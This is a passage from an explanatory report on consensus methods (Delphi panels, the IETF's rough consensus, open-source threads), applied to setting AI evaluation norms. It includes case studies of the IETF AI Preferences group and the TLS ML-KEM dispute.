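Lorenz and colleagues studied students guessing at crime statistics, not engineers judging a test procedure. They deliberately excluded authority, competition and group pressure, all of which exist among people who work in the same small field and may hire or review one another. The experiment therefore probably understates how much experts follow one another in ordinary meetings. Experts may also share more blind spots than students do, since their training is more uniform.

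The students had little to teach each other, however, because they could exchange numbers but no reasons, and most had only a vague idea of the answer. On a panel of evaluators, one person may have run agents at 50 million tokens and another may know how customers use them, so an exchange can combine knowledge that no one person has. According to the blog summary of Rowe and Wright's review, expert panels tended to gain more from Delphi than novices did. Lorenz and colleagues saw less harm on easier questions and among more confident people.

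According to the same summary, none of the 27 laboratory experiments followed the classical Delphi procedure, which also limits what they show. Most skipped the open first round, in which experts raise issues themselves, and some used almanac questions, such as the diameter of a planet, that leave little to discuss. Rowe and Wright argue that a properly run Delphi might do better than the experiments indicate. That is plausible, but nobody had run the studies needed to test it at the time.

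So the experiments are good evidence that showing people numbers makes them agree, whether or not it makes them right. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be on a panel of AI evaluators. They don't help decide whether a 5% success rate is worth ruling out, because that question has no true answer for a panel to approach.

### Trials inside real Delphi panels

Medical researchers have run randomised trials on real panels developing core outcome sets. These are lists of results that every trial of a treatment should measure, much like a reporting requirement for AI evaluations. Such a list has no correct version, so the panel trials can only show how procedure affects agreement.

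Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, studied three panels of patients and health professionals. Half of each panel saw only their own group's earlier scores, while the other half saw both groups' scores side by side. This made no difference to how often people changed a score or by how much, but patients and professionals agreed on more items after seeing both groups' scores (74% to 94%) than after seeing only their own (65% to 82%).

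The advantage seems to depend on groups starting far apart. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues) compared the same two kinds of feedback with a third that pooled everyone's scores, using a prostate cancer panel. It found no meaningful difference, but patients and professionals already agreed on at least 84% of items before seeing any feedback. For a panel on AI evaluation, separate feedback would probably matter most where developers and regulators initially disagree.

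Emphasising the most popular items in feedback had little effect in one Delphi study. Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, showed some obesity-surgery specialists a list of the five items most often rated critical in round one. The share who rated those items critical rose by 3.2 percentage points, against 2.3 among specialists who saw only the usual medians. The larger change was in the number of items that passed the 70% mark, which rose from 58 to 70 of 97 in one group and from 53 to 66 in the other, so a round meant to shorten the list lengthened it. An institute that wants a short list of things evaluators must report should therefore cap its length or make panellists rank items, because rating each one separately lets most of them through.

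Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, randomly assigned 222 parents, clinicians and researchers to an ordinary three-round survey or to a real-time version, in which people rated an item, immediately saw how others had rated it and could then revise their rating. In the real-time version, 83% finished, compared with 54% in the three-round survey. Most real-time participants kept their first rating. Among those who changed it, later arrivals ended closer to the group's mean than early ones, perhaps because of herding or perhaps because they had more answers to learn from.

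The two surveys led to different conclusions on 28% of the items. Some of that difference is due to chance. Chalmers and colleagues found that their two groups disagreed on 11% of items in the first round, before the instructions differed. A similar share of any panel's list may depend more on who happened to be on the panel than on the method.

### Rounds, hums and threads

The causes of herding depend on what people can see before they commit to a position, and this differs a good deal among the three ways of reaching agreement. IETF working groups discuss proposals on public mailing lists and at meetings, where a chair may ask people to hum for or against an option and compare the volume. Open-source contributors argue in public threads attached to a proposed change.

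| Setting | Do people see other answers before giving their own? | Do they know whose answers they are? |
|---|---|---|
| First Delphi round | No | No |
| Later Delphi rounds | Yes, in summary | No |
| IETF hum | They hear the discussion, but each side hums together | Mostly not, apart from their neighbours' |
| Public mailing list | Yes, one at a time | Yes |
| Open-source thread | Yes, one at a time | Yes, and often who is a maintainer |

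Experiments that compare all these settings directly are hard to find, so this ranking is inferred from how each method works. A first Delphi round gives participants the least opportunity to herd. A hum prevents a cascade among those humming, because everyone on the same side hums at once, though a persuasive earlier speaker may already have swayed them. Mailing lists and code threads are the most prone to herding, because signed answers arrive one after another and stay visible. A maintainer whose opinion everyone reads first is in much the same position as the hub of a centralised network. Lazy consensus is also hard to interpret, because silence may mean agreement, deference or that nobody read the proposal.

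However, public threads have a large advantage over a bare questionnaire because participants can post evidence. The cascade among the 21 experts happened because they posted verdicts without evidence. If each had posted their own trial result, the last expert would have seen 21 results, and the group would have done as well as the private vote. Engineers arguing over a change to testing software often attach logs and test runs. A signed thread with evidence may serve a group better than an anonymous round that returns only a median.

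### Keeping the information that convergence destroys

Among the remedies, sharing the reasons behind answers has the best experimental support. The blog summary of Rowe and Wright's review describes a study in which some people merely answered again, others saw means and medians, and others saw reasons without any averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but theirs was the only group whose changes improved accuracy. In another study, giving reasons along with the median and range worked better than giving the median and range alone. Two studies known through a blog summary are weak evidence, but the result fits the arithmetic, since reasons help people judge which answers should change their minds. Many panels still don't share reasons. In one of the reviews that *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* compares, 58% of the studies that described their feedback had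 given only numbers.

Collecting private first answers takes even less effort. Organisers of a Delphi panel do it anyway, and a working group's chair or a maintainer could ask for written positions before opening a discussion. Publishing the first round's result also seems worthwhile, because in the Zurich experiment it was about as accurate as the last round's and represented the uncertainty better. Readers could then see any large shift between the two and ask what caused it. The shift is probably learning if the written reasons contain a new fact, but probably not if they contain little beyond "I see that most people disagree".

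A narrow interquartile range in the final round can reflect fatigue and imitation as well as real agreement, so a careful report also gives the range from round one. Organisers should also break the answers down by group. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, warns that pooled feedback hides differences between kinds of participant and makes the result depend on how many of each took part. If ten developers favour a limit of 10 million tokens and ten regulators favour 50 million, the pooled median is 30 million, a limit that nobody favours.

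The case for recording dissent rests more on argument than on experiment. A minority report preserves an idea that someone can test later, though it does not make the group's answer more accurate. In the token example, the expert who said 60 million was further from the truth than the one who said 30 million, but was the only one to put the limit above 40 million. If a norm adopted 30 million and included the objection and the reason for it, the next evaluator would know to run the agent at 60 million tokens and see whether it solves more tasks.

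When rounds leave experts divided, Saeri and colleagues suggest following up with adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a test that both sides accept. This suits disputes about budgets and attempts, which an evaluator can often settle in days. The method is less suited to their own panel's sharpest disagreements, because those concerned the probability of catastrophes that have no historical record to check against.

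## How does the Internet Engineering Task Force reach rough consensus?

The IETF makes its decisions on public mailing lists, where signed messages arrive one after another, which encourages herding. Its main defence is that chairs judge whether a group agrees by looking for unanswered technical objections, and give little weight to how many people are on each side. Engineers have used this rule to agree on many of the protocols that carry web pages and email, but reaching agreement this way can take a long time, as the IETF's work on AI shows.

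### From one person's draft to a published standard

The IETF has no members, and anyone may join a mailing list, criticise a document or write one. Participants speak as individuals, though 53% of the community work in industry, according to a 2025 survey (IETF, 2026). This openness is one practical reason the IETF does not vote, because, as Resnick points out, nobody could say who was entitled to.

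Working groups write most of the standards. Each group has a charter, which lists what it will produce and what is out of scope, and one or more chairs who run the discussion. An area director supervises the groups in one technical field. The area directors form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves charters and finished documents. Work can stall before a group exists. In July 2026, for example, the IETF deferred a charter on agent discovery (how AI agents find one another).

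A standard usually begins as an individual draft, a proposal that one or more authors post under their own names. Former IETF chair Alissa Cooper explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that people submit more than 1,000 of these drafts a year and that they have no formal standing. A draft lapses after six months unless someone updates it.

A working group adopts a draft if it reaches rough consensus that the draft is a good starting point. From then on the group controls the text, and the editors write what the group agrees. Participants debate the draft on the mailing list and at meetings, but any decision made at a meeting is provisional until the chairs confirm it on the list, where people who could not attend can object.

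When the chairs think the text is finished, they announce a working-group last call for final objections, usually about two weeks long. If the document passes, the Internet Engineering Steering Group opens a second last call to the whole IETF for at least two weeks. This lets specialists from other fields find problems that the working group missed, such as a security hole. The area directors then review the document, and any one of them can file a "discuss", which blocks it until the concern is resolved.

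The IETF publishes approved documents as RFCs ("Requests for Comments"). The text of an RFC never changes, so correcting a standard means publishing a new one. Many RFCs are not standards, and some only give information or describe experiments. Anyone who thinks a chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal, ultimately to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein appealed to the IAB over a draft on the encryption method ML-KEM, and the IAB (2026) answered in June 2026.

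### Why objections count for more than votes

For years the IETF's guidance allowed chairs to judge consensus by counting heads. Its 1994 guidelines for working groups described consensus as the group's "dominant view". The 1998 version added that 51% is not enough and that 99% is better than rough, which encourages chairs to look for a percentage in between. Resnick wrote RFC 7282 in 2014 because he thought many chairs were in effect holding votes. The document is informational and changes no rules, so chairs don't have to follow its advice.

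Resnick first advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, rather than whether everyone is OK with it. A chair who asks "Is everyone OK with format A?" will hear from everybody who would have preferred something else. The same happens with format B, and the group appears to be deadlocked. If the chair instead asks whether anyone cannot live with format A, the objections come mostly from people who think it will fail. Evaluators choosing how many attempts to allow an AI agent could ask the same question to find the few people for whom ten attempts would ruin the test, without collecting everyone's favourite number.

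The group must then address each objection, but it doesn't have to change the document to accommodate it. Addressing an objection means understanding the problem, working out what would happen if the document stayed as it is, and giving the objector a reason for the decision. In Resnick's example, someone complains that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y is more elegant. The others agree, but they have a lot of working code similar to X and think an untested design is too risky. The chair may then declare rough consensus for X even though the objector is still unhappy, but can't do so merely because many people have replied that the objection is invalid.

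Resnick also warns against two kinds of false agreement. The first occurs when an objector gets tired and gives in, leaving the objection unanswered, much as when a Delphi panellist moves to the edge of the range to avoid writing a defence. The second is horse-trading. If one evaluator drops a sound objection to a rule on attempts in return for another's silence about a rule on token limits, the group adopts two flawed rules without objection.

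This way of thinking explains Resnick's two most surprising claims. The first is that 100 people for and five against might not be rough consensus. Suppose five participants object that a new protocol will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down, and nobody replies. Even if 100 people then write that the document is ready, the group does not have rough consensus, because nobody has addressed the objection. A Delphi panel with a 75% rule would have passed the document.

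The second claim is that five people for and 100 against might still be rough consensus. In Resnick's example, a few experts have designed a protocol around a well-understood algorithm. One of them prefers a newer algorithm that works especially well on his company's hardware, and the others explain why they consider it riskier. He then persuades 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to write in support of the newer algorithm. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no answer. The group has already dealt with the only objection, so the chair can declare consensus, though Resnick admits this would be a very hard call. The rule protects a group against recruited supporters only if the chair understands the subject well enough to judge whether an objection has been answered, and is willing to overrule 100 people.

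Humming fits the same approach because the chair uses it only to decide where to begin. If option A gets the louder hum, the group can start by discussing objections to A, then move on to B if one of them is fatal. A show of hands would give the same information, but people would be tempted to count the hands and treat the matter as settled. The chair may even start with A when it gets a few loud hums and B gets many half-hearted ones, since B's supporters might not mind losing. When the hums are equally loud, some groups have tossed a coin to choose which proposal to discuss first.

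Hums can be misleading. Some people hum louder than others, and the order of the questions can change the result. A hum late in the discussion may also discourage someone who has spotted a real problem from raising it.

### Running code, and its equivalent for a test

In 1992 David Clark, an internet engineer, told an IETF meeting that its participants believed in "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" means that a design that works in practice counts for more than one that looks good on paper. The IETF holds hackathons alongside its meetings so that people can build what the drafts describe, and participants announced more than 45 projects for the one in July 2026. A document can become a Proposed Standard, the first level, without any working implementation, but to become an Internet Standard, the higher level, it needs wide use and at least two independent implementations that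 work together.

Independence matters because people who write a text together share assumptions that the text leaves out. Two teams that build software from the text alone will fill those gaps differently, and their programs will fail to communicate.

An evaluation norm could be tested in a similar way. Two teams that had no part in writing it would test the same model on the same tasks, using only the written norm, and compare their scores. Suppose the norm's only instruction is "allow ten attempts per task." Evaluators B and C both follow it, yet they will probably reach opposite verdicts on the bug, because B allows each attempt 10 million tokens and C only 2 million. The mismatch would reveal the missing token limit, which might never have come up on a mailing list where each reader had their own usual limit in mind.

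Such a norm would have to specify how close the scores should be. If each team makes one attempt at each of 500 tasks, and the model has a 60% chance on every task, each team's score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so chance alone would put them more than 6 points apart about once in 20 trials. Real benchmarks include tasks that a model always or never solves, and these add no randomness, so the usual gap should be smaller. A gap of more than 6 points would suggest that the norm leaves something out.

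However, matching scores show only that the norm's text is clear. If the norm fixed the limit at 2 million tokens, both teams would reliably report that the agent cannot fix the bug, and both would be wrong. Companies also have a stronger reason to agree on networking standards than on AI evaluations, because a device that uses a private protocol is of little use. An AI developer has no such need to match a rival's scores, and may gain from a test that makes its own model look good.

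### What happens when there is money at stake

The IETF has already been through one sharp rise in commercial interest. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied why its standards took longer to produce between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from a research network into a business.

Simcoe starts with a model of bargaining under a consensus rule. If two versions of a standard would work equally well but benefit different companies, each company has a reason to hold out for the version that benefits it. Holding out becomes more attractive as more money depends on the choice, so agreement takes longer even if the engineering is no harder.

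To test this, Simcoe compared documents meant to become standards with other RFCs, which lack the IETF's endorsement and so give companies less to fight over. Both kinds went through the same organisation in the same years, so overworked editors or crowded meetings alone should have slowed both. Simcoe also measured the share of each working group's participants who came from companies, and called this the "suit-to-beard ratio". Delay was linked to commercial participation, particularly for documents meant to become standards, and Simcoe attributes the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard.

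This is better evidence than a simple trend, but it doesn't prove the cause. Companies are drawn to important subjects, and important standards may be harder to write for technical reasons. The comparison with other RFCs controls only for difficulties that both kinds of document share.

Test procedures for AI could produce the same kind of conflict. A developer whose agent needs a lot of computing to do well gains from a high token limit, while a rival whose agent needs little gains from a low one. Either could defend its preference on technical grounds.

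### The AI Preferences working group

The IETF's most prominent attempt at AI standards concerns the content that AI companies take from websites. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages are off limits to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. The file controls which crawlers may fetch a page but not what companies do with it afterwards. A publisher who wanted to appear in search results but keep articles out of AI training had to look up each company's training crawler and write a separate rule for it.

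The AI Preferences working group aimed to give publishers a common way to state preferences about AI use of their content. The IETF approved the group's charter on 7 January 2025, with both main documents due on 31 August, according to the group history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. One document would define a vocabulary of preferences, and the other would explain how to attach them to web content. The charter ruled out work on enforcement and auditing, so the group only had to agree on what a preference meant.

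At first the work went well. The chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, reported in June that it was nearly complete. In the IETF's *AI Preferences*, the minutes of a July meeting, participants say they want something good enough to ship quickly, not something perfect. *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), a note from Open Future, the policy organisation whose proposal became the basis of the vocabulary, describes a two-day design meeting that month. It reports that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus, though two issues remained.

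The last call in September failed. As the chairs explain in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), several participants objected to the whole approach. They argued that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so telling a company not to use AI on a page is like telling it not to use Python. Search engines use AI at almost every stage, so a publisher who refused "AI" might unintentionally refuse search as well. The group postponed both deadlines by a year, to August 2026.

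In their slides for a meeting the next month, *AI Preferences Zürich* (IETF, 2025), the chairs noted that many new participants had joined since the group seemed to converge, and that nobody had realised how strongly people disagreed. By Resnick's standard, an objection with substance counts whenever it arrives and whoever makes it, and this one had substance. The last call is meant to stop flawed designs before publication, and it stopped this one. The earlier agreement was real, but only among the people who had been there. A Delphi panel with a fixed membership would probably have finished on time and published the flawed design.

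After Zürich, the editors proposed new categories based on what a system does with content. Publishers could state preferences about the production of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots), AI output, and search. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes this as a move from categories of input to categories of output. But the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) for the November meeting in Montreal describes the group as "back to square one", with disputes over every proposed term.

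The IETF's published minutes from Montreal show why this subject lacks the benefit of running code. One of the editors asked how anybody could test whether a company had respected a preference. Compliance with robots.txt is easy to test by checking whether the crawler requested the page. Publishers, however, want to know whether their material ended up in an AI system's output, which an outsider can seldom find out. Two companies could implement the same preference differently and never discover the difference.

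By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms and was aiming for a "minimum viable product", according to published IETF minutes. Nottingham complained that the group made progress at its meetings but little between them, which is a serious problem because the IETF is supposed to make decisions by email.

A three-day meeting in April made more progress. Participants dropped the word "large" from the description of AI models because they had no practical way to define it. They also considered two definitions of AI training. The narrower one covered only models with generative abilities or a generative purpose, and some feared that a company could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate text. In a poll, participants strongly preferred the broader definition. In another, 75% favoured dropping a requirement that search excerpts be "verbatim", so that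 search engines could, for example, translate them. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) treat these results as starting points for the mailing list to confirm, which is how Resnick thinks polls should work, although a 75% majority is bound to influence later discussion.

The August 2026 deadline passed without a finished standard. The table compares the chairs' impressions in October 2025 with Cooper's account from 4 November 2026.

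| Preference | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | Consensus seemed possible | Nearly settled, with some wording open |
| Search | New definition proposed, without consensus | Mostly agreed, provisionally |
| AI use, such as fetching a page to answer a user's question | Little consensus | Still in dispute |

Progress has been slowest on "AI use", the term with the most immediate commercial consequences. If a chatbot answers a question from a publisher's article, the reader may never visit the publisher's site. Participants in the April meeting said that chatbot answers were already replacing search traffic and hurting small publishers. The slow progress fits Simcoe's explanation, although "AI use" is also harder to define than "AI training".

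In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI went ahead without the working group and announced that they would support a signal that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had proposed in an individual draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. The signal uses the existing robots.txt format, so a publisher can refuse AI training by all participating companies with one short rule. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to implement it "in the coming months". The proposal borrows the working group's definition of training but offers no equivalent signal for search or AI use. It has no official status, but Cooper expects it could become the standard in practice, whatever the working group decides.

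The IETF met in San Francisco from 16 to 20 November. Five days later, the group's chairs sent a message, *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* (Nottingham, 2026), saying that participants had increasingly been raising questions about antitrust law. The chairs ruled sustained arguments on the subject out of scope and said they would moderate anyone who continued them. People may still state briefly that antitrust rules prevent them from joining a discussion, and may take concerns to the IETF's lawyers. The ruling is reasonable, since engineers cannot decide whether a company is abusing its market power, but it also means the group has no way to address some participants' objections. Almost two years after the charter, the group had still not published a standard.

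### Attempts, budgets and deadlock

Suppose evaluator B submits a draft with two rules. The first requires evaluators to report the number of attempts and the token limit. The second requires them to allow ten attempts of 10 million tokens each when testing what an agent can do. The first rule should pass without much trouble, but the second will attract objections.

A small laboratory might object that it can't afford ten attempts at each task. At the roughly $10 a run that AISI paid, ten attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost about $50,000. The group might allow fewer attempts if the laboratory reports which success rates the test could not rule out. Or it might answer that a cheaper test would miss too much, and leave the laboratory unhappy.

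Another evaluator cites AISI's cybersecurity tests to argue that 10 million tokens is too few. If nobody answers this objection, the draft doesn't have rough consensus, even if 100 people support it. The group could change the rule to require evaluators to raise the limit until the success rate levels off, or to report that it was still rising. If a company with a cheap, fast agent gets 100 employees to write in favour of a limit of 2 million, the chair can ask them for evidence that 2 million is enough and disregard their support if they provide none.

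Rough consensus works when an objection has a technical answer or involves a trade-off that engineers can weigh, but it deadlocks when the objection concerns values. For example, a regulator may want tests that can rule out a 5% success rate, while a developer thinks ruling out 10% is enough, which takes about half as many attempts. Both understand the arithmetic, so further explanation won't help, and the chair has no technical reason to overrule either of them. The sensible course is to set the threshold outside the group. If a government or the charter specifies 5%, the engineers can work out how to test for it.

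Deadlock is also likely when one side is content to have no standard. A developer that benefits from today's loose practice has no reason to compromise, because that practice continues during the discussion.

Some disagreements that look like deadlock are easy to resolve because any agreed answer would do. For example, the evaluators might be split over whether a second submission counts as a new attempt. In 2004 the IETF participant Ted Hardie proposed, as an experiment, several procedures for groups that agree they need a decision but cannot agree on which one, including choosing at random. A coin toss would be a good way to define "attempt", but nobody would accept one to choose between 5% and 10% for a test of whether an agent can break into a hospital's network.

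A group can also publish the part it agrees on. B's reporting rule doesn't depend on the dispute over token limits, so it could go to last call while that dispute continues. In October 2025, the chairs of the AI Preferences group asked whether the group could deliver the training preference on its own. A year later it still had not, and the four companies were promising to support a training preference themselves.

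## Who decides that a consensus exists, and can outsiders check it?

Rough consensus relies on a chair to judge whether a group agrees. When the AI Preferences chairs found that their group disagreed, the group kept talking. The decision is harder when chairs think the group should go ahead even though respected specialists still object. The chairs of the IETF working group for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, faced this decision over a specification the group debated from April 2025 to July 2026. The group's mail and the decisions on appeals are public, so outsiders can check much of what the chairs did.

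### What the group disagreed about

When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a secret key for encrypting what they send. For years, browsers and websites have mostly done this with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. An attacker who records traffic today could decrypt it once such a machine exists. ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024, is a newer method designed to resist quantum computers.

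TLS can use ML-KEM alone or in a hybrid connection, which combines it with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both. The IESG approved a hybrid specification as a Proposed Standard, and the dispute was about whether to publish a second specification for ML-KEM alone. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) sets out the second specification.

Opponents regard the hybrid as a safeguard with little overhead. It adds 32 bytes to a common 1,184-byte ML-KEM key, according to figures that John Mattsson of Ericsson posted to the group. Bernstein (2026), in *WG Last Call*, expects attackers to break more keys through bugs in the new software than through quantum computers, even years after the first quantum attacks.

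Supporters answer that some buyers, especially those following US government security rules, want ML-KEM alone, and that one method is simpler than two. Mattsson wanted the smallest version because some older network equipment drops the longer opening message of a hybrid connection. Software that uses ML-KEM alone already existed, so refusing to publish would not have stopped people from using it.

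### From adoption to approval

On 1 April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether it should adopt the ML-KEM draft as a starting point. Two weeks later Sean Turner, one of the chairs, announced that "it looks like we have consensus" (Turner, 2025, *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*). He mentioned a concern that the group could deal with later, but gave no count. Bernstein complained the same day and later began a series of appeals.

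The first working-group last call ended in November. In December, Turner's co-chair, Joseph Salowey, reported that the group did not have consensus to publish (Salowey 2025, *WG Last Call*). He wrote that the largest number of participants wanted to publish the text unchanged, a significant number wanted changes first, and a small but vocal number did not want it published at all. The chairs sent the draft back to have text added on why someone might prefer a hybrid. This ruling is good evidence that the chairs were not just following the larger side.

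A second last call, in February 2026, produced no decision. In March the chairs said they had to work through the objections before they could tell whether the group had rough consensus. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, puts the result at 22 to 21 against publication and complains that the chairs never published a count. Lee was campaigning against the draft, so this figure needs some caution.

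The chairs opened a third call on 24 June, asking more bluntly whether the group should publish a specification for ML-KEM alone. Repeating a call until it succeeds has the same flaw as running Delphi rounds until an item passes. But here the text had changed between calls, and in the IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026) the chairs promised to stop discussing the draft if there was no rough consensus.

Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July. In *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026), quantum-security consultant Marin Ivezic reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had already been taking part or had demonstrated expertise, and that supporters also outnumbered opponents among all respondents. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August. The draft passed, and by 12 October it was waiting to be edited for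 publication as an informational RFC.

### Can an outsider repeat the count?

In April 2025, an outsider could check whether a consensus existed. Paul Wouters, then the area director responsible for the group, defended the adoption decision by citing 67 responses and a vast majority in favour. Wouters (2025) added that the result could be "independently verified by anyone reading the email thread". Thomas Bellebaum, a participant, read the thread and counted 22 people for adoption and seven against. Bernstein (2025) used this tally to demand an explanation from the chairs.

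The 67 responses had come from about 30 people. Wouters later published a list of their names, with 23 for adoption, six against and one undecided. The correction did not reverse the decision, because about three quarters of the people still supported adoption, but it showed that there were more than a few opponents.

Nobody outside the IETF leadership can repeat the July 2026 count, because the chairs did not say whom they included. That choice could greatly affect the result. In an invented example, 60 people respond, 33 for publication and 27 against, which is 55% support. The chairs set aside 20 of them as newcomers without expertise, 5 supporters and 15 opponents. Support among the remaining 40 is then 28 of 40, or 70%. If the chairs had accepted eight of those 15 opponents as experts, support would have been 28 of 48, or 58%. An outsider with all 60 messages could not tell which figure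 is fair without knowing how the chairs decided who was an expert.

Hours after the declaration, Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's work on post-quantum cryptography, asked the chairs for the numbers and the method. Salowey replied the next day that the emails were public and that no specific threshold defines rough consensus. He said the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

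The refusal has a reasonable basis in how the IETF works. Nobody had promised participants a ballot, and Resnick advises chairs against treating numbers as decisive. Publishing an exact tally might also encourage both sides to recruit more people next time. But the chairs had introduced the fraction, and if it helped them decide, readers need to know how they calculated it. Otherwise, the announcement should have rested on the answers to the objections. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible result and faults only the counting, which seems right. The chairs' earlier willingness to rule against the largest group makes it easier to believe that they acted in good faith, but it doesn't show whether the 7/10 is correct.

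### Newcomers on both sides

The chairs had a good reason to separate newcomers from regular participants, because both sides had been recruiting. On 25 June, Housley asked people at the IEEE, another standards body, to state their opinions in the last call (*Please participate in the TLS WG Last Call on draft-ietf-tls-mlkem*, 2026). The message was neutrally worded, but the IEEE's Wi-Fi group had already declared its support in *Liaison communication to IETF regarding draft-ietf-tls-mlkem* (IEEE 802.11, 2026). A week later, Lee asked readers of a cryptography mailing list to take part and linked to instructions on Bernstein's website.

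Wouters (2026) called Lee's appeal "ballot stuffing" in an organisation that does not hold votes. Dukhovni (2026) thought the campaigns had substantially undermined the call and did not envy the chairs who had to judge it. Bernstein makes a similar accusation against the other side in *Violations of the individual-participants rule*, claiming that someone solicited the IEEE letter to "help show consensus for publication" and citing slides by an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA). This claim is separate from the question of whether the NSA's purchasing power had influenced the group over a longer period.

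Resnick's remedy is to ask recruited supporters for new information, which protects a group against a crowd without silencing a newcomer who has noticed a real flaw, as the late arrivals in the AI Preferences group had. Counting only established participants and recognised experts is quicker, but the chairs must then also decide whether each person qualifies.

For example, Lee says an NSA employee named Mike Jenkins supported publication in his first message to the group. The chairs may have excluded Jenkins as a newcomer or counted him as an expert, and either choice would be easy to defend. Outsiders cannot find out which they did, so neither critics who suspect the chairs of favouring the NSA nor supporters who suspect the critics of paranoia can check their suspicions.

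### Which objections received an answer

Under Resnick's rule, whether the group answered each objection matters more than the headcount. The drafts and the mail show what happened to the main objections.

| Objection | Response | Did the objector accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| The group needs a formal analysis of the security of ML-KEM alone (Muhammad Usama Sardar) | Changes in the eighth version of the draft | Yes, but took no position on publication |
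| ML-KEM gives the other computer raw output from a random-number generator (Jacob Appelbaum) | A new warning, which cites a known attack on TLS | Not clear |
| Readers will treat any RFC as an endorsement (Bernstein, Tanja Lange) | A definition of the registry's "N" mark | No |
| ML-KEM alone gives up the protection of a second method (Bernstein, Nadim Kobeissi) | A statement that hybrids stay secure if one part fails, and advice to weigh the choice | No |

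The chairs respond to the charge of endorsement by saying that the specification carries no recommendation. A public registry marks each of the specification's three options "N" under "Recommended". According to the draft, this means the IETF has made no statement about whether the method is suitable, and the draft's explanation includes the words "no consensus exists".

Bernstein doubts that purchasing managers ever look at that registry, and Ivezic agrees that procurement officers tend to stop reading at "RFC". The IETF's records also show that the published document will carry the standard wording about consensus. The group can agree to publish a document without agreeing that anyone should use what it describes, but a buyer could easily miss the difference. Rich Salz, who opposed adopting the draft in 2025, defends the practice, arguing that the IETF's job is to explain how to do something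 for those who want to, even if it is not the best option (Salz, 2026).

The objection about giving up the second method is the hardest to settle because both sides accept the technical facts but disagree about how much risk to let users take. Nobody has shown that ML-KEM is broken, and nobody disputes that a hybrid would survive if it were. Nico Williams (2025), replying to Bernstein during the adoption call, called the disagreement a policy question rather than a fatal technical flaw. Williams was not keen on ML-KEM alone but defended the chairs' decision in another message.

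Bernstein disagrees because the group's charter tasks it with improving security, and a specification that removes a layer of protection seems to do the opposite. A chair can't settle this by finding the technically correct answer, so the best they can do is state openly that the group has accepted a risk some members consider unacceptable, and give the reason.

The supporters' reasons also conflicted. Bernstein points out that some said hardly anyone outside the NSA would use ML-KEM alone, while another emphasised that Chrome already supported it. Use by only a few agencies would limit the damage from a flaw, but it would also weaken the case for an internet specification. A chair who had to write down why the objection failed would have had to choose between these arguments or explain how both could be true. Publishing reasons is therefore useful even when they persuade nobody, because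 writing them down reveals contradictions that can't be seen in a headcount.

Critics also object to how the IETF handled dissent. Bernstein complains that the chairs told participants to refrain from further discussion, although IETF rules require open discussion to resolve disagreements. Lee reports that the IESG accepted an appeal against the moderation of Bernstein's messages. Bernstein's case still reached the record, which contains a long statement by Bernstein from the third call and seven of the 20 replies to the August last call on the group's own list. But moderation could discourage others from objecting, and nobody can tell from the archive how many people decided to stay silent.

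### What the appeals checked

Bernstein's complaint about adoption went from the chairs to the area director, then to the IESG and the IAB. More than six months passed before anyone above the chairs fully answered whether the group had rough consensus. Wouters refused to process the complaint in June 2025, partly because it came with a legal notice that denied the IETF the right to modify it. The IESG upheld that refusal in October and told Bernstein to refile (*Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, 2025).

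Bernstein appealed again, and on 31 October the IESG decided that the one remaining question was whether the chairs had called rough consensus appropriately. It referred that question to the responsible area director, still Wouters, who had publicly declared the consensus obvious in April. Wouters concluded that the chairs were right, but this time listed the participants by name and responded to the opponents' main arguments. The appeal therefore produced an explanation that others could check, but it left the decision to someone who had already taken a side.

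Bernstein continued to appeal, and the IAB denied the last appeal on adoption on 30 June 2026, more than 14 months after the chairs' announcement. It did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion under IETF rules, but it observed that the area director's first account "did not accurately describe the record". When people began quoting this phrase to suggest that Bernstein had won, the IAB clarified that the remark concerned the accuracy of the account and was not a finding of bad faith. Wouters reproduced the clarification in July.

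Reviewers in an appeal of this kind check only whether the chair's decision was within bounds, so two chairs could reach opposite conclusions from the same messages and both survive. That makes the published reasons more important, since nobody else will redo the assessment. The IESG's October ruling allowed its members to deliberate in private as long as they presented "the decisions themselves and their rationale" in public. The ruling covers only the IESG and its members, but the same rule would be sensible for chairs. Ivezic found no appeal against the July declaration as of 1 August.

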